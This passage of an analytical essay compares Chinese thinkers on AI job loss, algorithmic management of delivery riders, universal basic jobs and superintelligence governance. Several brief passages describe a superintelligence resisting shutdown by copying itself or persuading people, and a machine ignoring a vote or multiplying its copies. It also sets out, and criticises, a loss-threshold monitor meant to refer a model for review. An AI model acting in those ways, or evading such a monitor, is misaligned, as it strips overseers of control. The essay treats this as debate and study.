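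The last 1% is a further problem for the forecast. ShanghaiTech's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026) contrasts the explosive growth that the economist Anton Korinek considers possible with Charles Jones's theory of "weak links", in which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and AI does 99 of them instantly. The project now takes one hour of human work, and anyone who can do that work becomes very valuable. But everyone would stay fully employed only if there were a hundred times as many projects. The theory is therefore a reason to expect some human work to remain, but it doesn't guarantee enough for everyone.

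### Longer and shorter supply chains

Earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and people found new ones. Zhang argues that AI will be different because of its effect on supply chains. Early industrial technology lengthened them, he says, so the gains spread to many people, whereas automation since the 1970s has shortened them.

The first half of this history is too optimistic. Wages hardly rose in the early decades of British industrialization, a period the economic historian Robert Allen calls "Engels' pause". By his figures, output per worker grew 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew 12%. Wages outpaced output only later, rising 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose 90%. The cotton industry's supply chains had stretched from American plantations to Lancashire mills long before then. Allen attributes the delay to the need to build up capital, which kept profits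 high and wages low.

Zhang could accept this correction and might even welcome it. Sixty years is longer than a working life, so technology's eventual boost to wages was little comfort to a hand-loom weaver in 1820. 第一财经's *AI就业末日为何不会到来* (2026) rejects the idea of a jobs apocalypse but argues that the danger is AI advancing faster than society can adapt. The optimists and Zhang are fairly close on that point.

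Zhang is right about the direction of change since the 1970s but probably wrong about the mechanism. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared the tasks that automation took from American workers with the new tasks that technology created for them. From 1947 to 1987, the lost tasks reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and the new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the lost tasks reduced demand by about 0.70% a year and the new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Automation therefore became worse for workers, but about a decade later than in Zhang's account.

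Supply chains, however, grew longer during much of this time. The World Bank estimates that about half of world trade now passes through production chains that cross several borders, and that these chains expanded fastest between 1990 and 2008. China, Zhang's own country, benefited most, as its factories assembled parts from across Asia for customers in America and Europe. Its industrial boom, the largest of the period, is hard to reconcile with a theory that automation has been shortening supply chains since the 1970s.

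His argument would be stronger if it relied on tasks instead of supply chains. A power loom could not learn the railway and office jobs it created, whereas AI may learn new tasks about as quickly as they appear. The technologist Zhang Hongjiang (2025) similarly argues that earlier revolutions moved people from farms to factories and then to offices, but AI replaces the cognitive skills on which office work depends, so displaced drivers and junior analysts may find nothing equivalent. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the number of new tasks for people could then fall towards zero even while the economy creates many new tasks.

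### Delivery riders and algorithmic judgment

Zhang is more hopeful about people who work under algorithms, because he thinks algorithmic judgment is often fairer than human judgment. His example is delivery riders. He says a rider who earns 8,000 yuan a month is in the top 3% in China, which he infers from the number of people who pay income tax.

The number of taxpayers is a poor guide to the number of earners. Chinese income tax applies to earnings above 5,000 yuan a month, after deductions for social insurance contributions and allowances for children, elderly parents and housing. An employee on 8,000 yuan contributes about 840 yuan to social insurance. With a child (an allowance of 2,000 yuan) and an elderly parent (up to 3,000), that employee owes no tax. When the government raised the threshold from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan in 2018, the number of taxpayers fell from 187 million to 64 million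 by official estimates, though the change made nobody poorer. The remaining 64 million were under 5% of the population but about 15% of urban workers, so the percentage also depends on which group they are measured against.

Official wage statistics make the claim very hard to believe. In 2024 the average wage was about 10,300 yuan a month in urban non-private units, which include government bodies and state companies, and about 5,800 yuan in private ones. In the statistics bureau's household survey, the richest fifth of the population had a disposable income of about 8,200 yuan a month per head, an average that includes children and other relatives with no earnings. A rider earning 8,000 yuan a month is doing well for someone without a degree, but almost certainly isn't in the top 3%.

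Many riders don't earn that much over a year, either. The delivery company Meituan reported 7.45 million riders on its platform in 2023, nearly half of whom worked fewer than 30 days that year. Riders also pay for their own bikes and batteries. Cao Yuanzheng, an economist at Tsinghua University, puts the number of riders at about 14 million, within a flexible workforce of over 200 million. Monthly income figures also don't reflect riders' lack of a pension. In *灵活就业不是新问题，社会保障需要新答案*, Cao (2026) explains that platforms mostly pay by the piece without fixed contracts, so it is unclear who should pay for riders' social insurance.

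Zhang still has a point about fairness. A dispatch system assigns orders without regard to a rider's accent or home village, and riders don't have to buy a boss dinner to get better ones. That is a real improvement for a migrant who has worked under a bad foreman.

But a company can apply a bad rule neutrally. In 2020 an investigation of delivery algorithms in the Chinese magazine *Renwu* (人物) reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders met the limits by speeding and running red lights, and the system could then use their faster times to shorten the limits again. The rule endangered riders even though it applied equally to all of them. In 2021 regulators made a human judgment about what a fair limit would be and told platforms to stop judging riders by the "strictest algorithm".

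### Universal basic jobs

Zhang's remedy for mass job replacement is to guarantee people work through universal basic jobs, rather than money through a universal basic income. Most Chinese proposals begin with money. According to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, the labour economist Cai Fang recommends living wages, pensions for all older people whether or not they have contributed, and broader income support. In *后AI时代最重要的问题*, the game developer Feng Ji (2026) wants to share the profits of AI equally among all citizens because he regards AI as the product of humanity's common heritage.

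In *要警惕技术乌托邦主义* ("Beware of Technological Utopianism"), the sociologist Sun Liping (2026) compares a society living on AI and basic income to the Gulf oil states, where governments don't need citizens' taxes and can use benefits to buy obedience. Sun also thinks people get much of their happiness from accomplishment at work, which a monthly payment can't replace.

Guaranteed jobs address the concern about accomplishment better than the concern about power. Some evidence that they help with accomplishment comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town where the employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident in 2020. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the programme improved participants' income, sense of purpose and social life. But if AI can do the work more cheaply, people in guaranteed jobs can't put pressure on anyone by striking. They would depend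 on the government almost as much as people on a basic income do.

The scheme would also need useful things for people to do. Yao Wei and Jiang Qian, whose paper Zhang Zhiwei summarizes in *悲观者正确，乐观者前行* (2026), propose a "fourth sector" of public services and social work to absorb workers from farming, industry and commercial services. They expect AI to polarize employment if policy stays the same, and attribute this to institutions as much as to technology.

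China has about 734 million workers. Paying 99% of them 3,000 yuan a month, the level Cao suggests for a basic guarantee, would cost about 26 trillion yuan a year, or roughly a fifth of China's GDP in 2024. That cost is very large but not absurd, and an economy in which AI did nearly all the work would presumably be much richer than China's was in 2024. The harder part would be collecting the money from the AI's owners.

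The remedy also changes what the 99% means. If governments can give people jobs that AI could do more cheaply, then 99% is the share of work that people could lose to AI in the market, and how many of them end up without a job depends on politics. AI could also shorten everyone's hours. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told an interviewer that in about ten years people might work only two days a week without a cut in pay (World Internet Conference, 2026). That would be 60% less work than a five-day week, and nobody would have to be unemployed.

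## How Zhang compares with other Chinese voices on AI risk

Zhang Xiaoyu was one of many people in China who wrote about the dangers of AI in 2025 and 2026. They disagreed about what AI is, what to fear from it, what to do about it and what counts as evidence. The others were writing about AI, not Zhang, so they did not make the comparisons with him below.

### Tool or successor

Zhang, who sees AI as a successor civilization, and Sun Xiaoxia, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, are near opposite ends of the range of Chinese views on AI risk. In *中国人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026) splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. He uses 能 for ability, meaning what a system can do and how fast, and 智 for judgment, which includes understanding, explaining and noticing one's own mistakes. He thinks today's AI has much more ability than judgment,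 and that people confuse the two because fluent output looks like understanding. He therefore warns against treating AI as a person too early, and thinks legal responsibility should mostly stay with those who develop, deploy or use it.

On this view, AI cannot be a party to a contract. But Sun is describing present systems, and in the last stage of his own scheme, ability and judgment merge. He could be right about AI today and Zhang about AI in a later decade.

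In a 2022 book, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang treated self-consciousness as the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. According to Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao worries less about what AI can do now than about a future machine that can reflect on itself and rewrite its own rules. That view may be too reassuring, because AI systems already write code for their successors even though no one has settled whether they are conscious.

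In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that the development from narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, through general AI to superintelligence is discontinuous. He describes breaks in which a tool becomes an agent, the agent becomes a knower whose experience no human body has had, and finally the way people exist changes. His best example is shutdown. People can throw away a hammer without owing it an explanation, but a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze, copy itself or persuade people not to go ahead.

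Zhang is on both sides of this dispute, because his idea of emergence implies a break, while his "human equivalent", a measure of AI's output in units of people, assumes continuity. If Yang is right, a data centre counted as a million people may do some things that a million people could not and still fail at tasks that any one person can do.

Yang's evidence for the breaks is thin. He cites a Google DeepMind robot that can pick out an object to use as an improvised hammer, and reads this as a degree of subjectivity. The example shows that the robot can generalize to a new task, which a good tool might also do. Yang acknowledges that the essay is speculation about possible futures. He also suggests that unconditional trust, like Abraham's in God, may be the only kind people can place in a superintelligence, whereas Zhang at least looks for a reason why the trust might be justified.

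### Harm that people welcome

Zhang worries that a superintelligence could ruin people by giving them what they want. Several of the others have much the same fear, though mostly about systems that already exist.

In *AI时代，我们正经历前所未有的人文危机*, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian (2026) describes AI as redefining what a human being is. Greek philosophy, Christianity and the Enlightenment each changed the definition too, he writes, after long arguments and sometimes wars, but now people are happily using chatbots without arguing about it. He fears that children who rely on AI from the start will never develop their own intelligence. He also worries about brain interfaces, which are on Zhang's list of gifts, because he thinks that if everyone connected to the same model, a person would be little more than a breathing USB stick.

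Feng Ji, the game developer, offers a stranger version. He suggests that the most successful parasite never hurts its host, but changes what the host finds rewarding so that the host willingly feeds it. He says people already buy electricity, chips and data for AI, and no company or country can stop while its rivals continue. Feng is half joking, and admits that AI condensed his list of points, including the last one, which mocks him for asking it to.

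The hypothesis is too broad because it also fits electricity. People built power stations and grids at enormous cost and came to depend on them, but electricity doesn't control anyone. The hypothesis would be more convincing with evidence that AI systems choose their answers to make users more dependent.

In their Fudan University report, Yang and colleagues describe a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues think the harm grew out of the relationship itself, so the usual method of estimating a harm's likelihood and severity no longer works. That goes too far, because doctors can estimate how often a drug causes a rare reaction even though it affects each patient differently, and researchers could do the same for chatbots. But the case does show that an AI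 system can do serious harm without being superintelligent or escaping human control.

### The owners and the machine

Zheng is as worried about the people who own AI as about AI itself. In his view, an AI platform has no boundaries and grows stronger as people use it, unlike an oilfield, which is limited in area and which a monopolist has to occupy. He thinks the conditions that once made it possible to break up monopolies, including a large middle class, strong unions, an independent press and some distance between politicians and capital, have all weakened. He expects a few people to end up controlling a great many others.

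Feng explains how workers would lose their power. Until now, only people could supply intelligence, and people sleep, fall ill and resign. An employer who wanted more intelligence had to hire more people. AI turns intelligence from labour into capital, which anyone with enough chips and electricity can copy. Feng adds that models learn new skills faster than people can retrain. His argument is close to Zhang's forecast that AI can replace 99% of jobs, and it is a better explanation than Zhang's theory of supply chains because it doesn't depend on how goods are made.

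In his economics, Zhang also expects the owners of machines to gain, but his contract is between humanity and a superintelligence and leaves out the owners. If a company or government still controlled the first superintelligence, people would need protection from that owner, and a threat from some later machine would offer little.

Official discourse came closer to Zhang's starting point in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Zhang would agree that human control of AI may fail.

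China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, which makes losing control a disaster to prevent. Zhang instead accepts AI as humanity's continuation and asks how people could live with it once they no longer control it. A governing party seems unlikely to adopt that position, since it would have to plan for its own loss of authority.

### Remedies, from smaller states to a vote for the machine

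The sociologist Zhao Dingxin would start with power among people. In *智人性与加速问题* ("Sapiensity and the problem of acceleration"), Zhao Dingxin (2026) argues that humans have five traits that nobody can change or reduce to one another:

- Competition feeds on itself, because losers copy the winners' weapons and methods.
- Beliefs change the things they are about, whether or not they are true.
- People invent their own tactics for each situation.
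- The passing actions of individuals can have enormous consequences.
- People evolved to live in small groups but now live in large states.

Concentrated power worsens the harm from all of these, and Zhao thinks power, unlike human nature, can change. He imagines loosely connected communities of a few hundred thousand to a few million people, with AI doing most of the production. Governments would provide only a few essential public goods. People would compete in sport, art and scholarship, but he would still discourage superstars. He concedes that such a society is almost impossible to achieve in full and offers it as a direction.

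Zhao Tingyang proposes nearly the opposite remedy. According to Zhou, he wants self-destruct mechanisms in any superintelligence and a world system, based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), with the authority to limit dangerous behaviour everywhere. Zhao Dingxin's small communities would find it hard to stop one of them from building a superintelligence. A world authority could perhaps do so, but it would itself be a great concentration of power.

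Sun Xiaoxia's proposal is much more modest. He wants the law to match a system's ability and judgment to its task. He would put judgment first in courts and schools, require both ability and judgment in medicine and driving, and let media and industry put efficiency first, provided they respect copyright, truthfulness and labour protection. He fears that anxiety will lead legislators to regulate as if bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence would all arrive together, when the chance of several harms at once is usually much lower than the chance of any one of them.

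That is correct, but it proves less than he suggests. If five harms each had an independent 20% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But legislators have to prepare for at least one of them happening, and the chance of that would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Sun's point is a stronger objection to long scenarios such as Zhang's, in which several things must all happen in order.

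The remedy most like Zhang's is the contract in the Fudan report. Yang and colleagues imagine a future with people whose thinking AI has reshaped, guardians who hold the contract's cryptographic keys, and people who refuse enhancement and live in reserves. When the parties revise the contract, a resident of a reserve has the same vote as a superintelligence. They argue that without equal votes the contract would be a command, which depends on force, and humans would have far less force than the superintelligence.

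However, an equal vote doesn't provide a way to enforce the contract. A superintelligence that lost the vote could ignore the result, or make a million copies of itself and demand a million votes. Zhang at least names a possible enforcer, a stronger successor, though its arrival and motives are doubtful.

The Fudan team goes further than Zhang in explaining how a contract would work from day to day. Software would compare the running model with a reference model as each reads the same text, and would stop for review when

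Σ (*ℓ*<sub>model</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>reference</sub>) > *τ*

where *ℓ* is each model's error in predicting the next piece of text, the sum runs over the whole task and *τ* is a limit that people set. A second program would then look for conflicting rules, such as "break down the door to save someone" and "do not damage property". In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the program would label the conflict "both true and false" and set it aside. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public would decide.

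The first step is the weak point, because surprise is a poor measure of moral difficulty. An unusual dialect might confuse the model even when nothing is at stake, while a familiar kind of cruelty might not surprise it. Referrals could also overwhelm the committee. If a system made a billion decisions a day and referred one in a million, the committee would face a thousand cases daily.

Scientists who work on AI safety tend to put more weight than Zhang does on what developers should build or refuse to build. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in Shanghai in calling for international red lines that outsiders can verify. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is closer to Zhang because he hopes that humans and AI can live together. "Redefining Superalignment" (2025), which Zeng co-wrote, proposes combining human oversight with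 AI that has self-awareness and empathy, and would therefore care about people for their own sake. Zhang's contract is meant to work on a machine that cares only about itself. That is an advantage if nobody knows how to build empathy, but a machine that did care would be much safer, because no later machine would have to watch it.

### What they offer as evidence

Zhang relies on historical cases, simple mathematics and analogies. Zhao Dingxin offers a reason to distrust that combination. He argues that the later a mechanism appeared in the Earth's history, the more it depends on circumstances. Newton's second law has applied to ordinary objects from the beginning. The law of prices could apply only once trade existed, and it holds in its pure form only when transport costs almost nothing and buyers are well informed. If he is right, we should least expect Zhang's simplest mathematical laws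 to hold in social history.

Zhao also notes that Malthus's law never acts alone in nature, because hunger, predators and disease all limit populations. He criticizes Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* for telling human history from a single angle, which makes it easy to select evidence that fits. The same criticism applies to Zhang when he uses emergence to explain ants, markets and AI.

It partly applies to Zhao too. His own theory runs from the formation of the Earth to AI, and he suggests that matter may have been developing toward something like humans. Some of his evidence is very slight, such as how differently drivers park outside a housing estate.

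Xu Yingjin, another Fudan philosopher, tests chatbots himself, as Zhang did with Claude. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, Xu (2025) asks whose values AI should follow, since people disagree. He compares OpenAI, which sets one standard for all ChatGPT users, to the centralized Qin empire. He compares the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets users download and retrain its model, to the looser Zhou kingdom. OpenAI's approach can flatten cultural differences, while DeepSeek's lets people remove the safeguards.

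Xu wants AI to form quick expectations, as people do, and to drop them when the facts contradict them. He defines prejudice as an expectation that persists despite striking counterexamples. He argues that large language models can't distinguish prejudices from other expectations because developers train them by rewarding the right output, much as psychologists once trained pigeons, and ignore how a mind revises its beliefs. He prefers designs with separate modules for functions such as perception, memory and planning.

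In one test, he asked about a novelist's use of a word for a cluster of plants to describe a group of young women. ChatGPT replied with remarks about personal space in different cultures, while DeepSeek explained the image well. When he posed as an unmarried woman whose parents wanted her to marry, DeepSeek advised her to put her own wishes first, which he took as a sign of Western liberalism in its training data. These are single conversations, and those with DeepSeek date from early 2025, so they can't establish limits that apply to all language models. He also cites a limit of about 4,000 characters on what ChatGPT could process at once, when other commercial models could already process whole novels.

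Xu's question about values is still a good one, and Zhang has no answer to it. The contract treats humanity as one party, but a superintelligence could spare everyone while imposing one group's values on the rest. Xu also gives reason to doubt the algorithmic judgment that Zhang trusts. He cites a study led by Zhou Kankan in Singapore, which tested models that describe pictures, and reports that most of them could not correct a stereotype when the picture contradicted it. Such a system can apply the same rule to everyone and still misjudge a polite courier because it associates couriers with being in a hurry.

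| Voice | What AI is | Main danger | Remedy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A successor civilization | Mass job loss; destruction or ruin by superintelligence | Civilization contract; universal basic jobs | History, simple mathematics, analogy |
| Yang and colleagues | A new agent, once superintelligent | A changed way of existing | Contract with equal votes; human committee | Philosophy, one legal case |
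| Xu | A machine trained by reward | Lost cultural variety or lasting prejudice | Designs that revise their own beliefs | Philosophy, his own chatbot tests |
| Zhao Dingxin | An accelerator of human tendencies | Concentrated power | Smaller, looser communities | Social theory, personal observation |
| Zheng | An environment that shapes people | Dependence; rule by technology owners | Education; leaving questions of meaning to humans | History of ideas |
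| Sun Xiaoxia | A tool with more ability than judgment | Using it for the wrong tasks | Law that matches systems to tasks | Legal theory |
| Feng | Intelligence as capital | Workers' loss of bargaining power | Equal dividends from AI wealth | Experience of the games industry |
| Zeng | A possible companion to humans | Superintelligence beyond human control | Oversight combined with empathy | Research on AI alignment |

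Zhang would not stand out much among these commentators without the contract. His fear for workers is close to Feng's, and his fear that AI's benefits will ruin people is close to Zheng's. He is unusual in expecting algorithms to treat people more fairly than other people do, and in trying to give a selfish superintelligence a reason to spare its makers. Most of the others want to keep people in charge, or to change how people share power and money among themselves.

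His contract could serve as a fallback if those efforts fail, but people couldn't simply keep it in reserve. It requires a second superintelligence that the first can't control, and the red lines that Yao and his colleagues want would make both harder to build.
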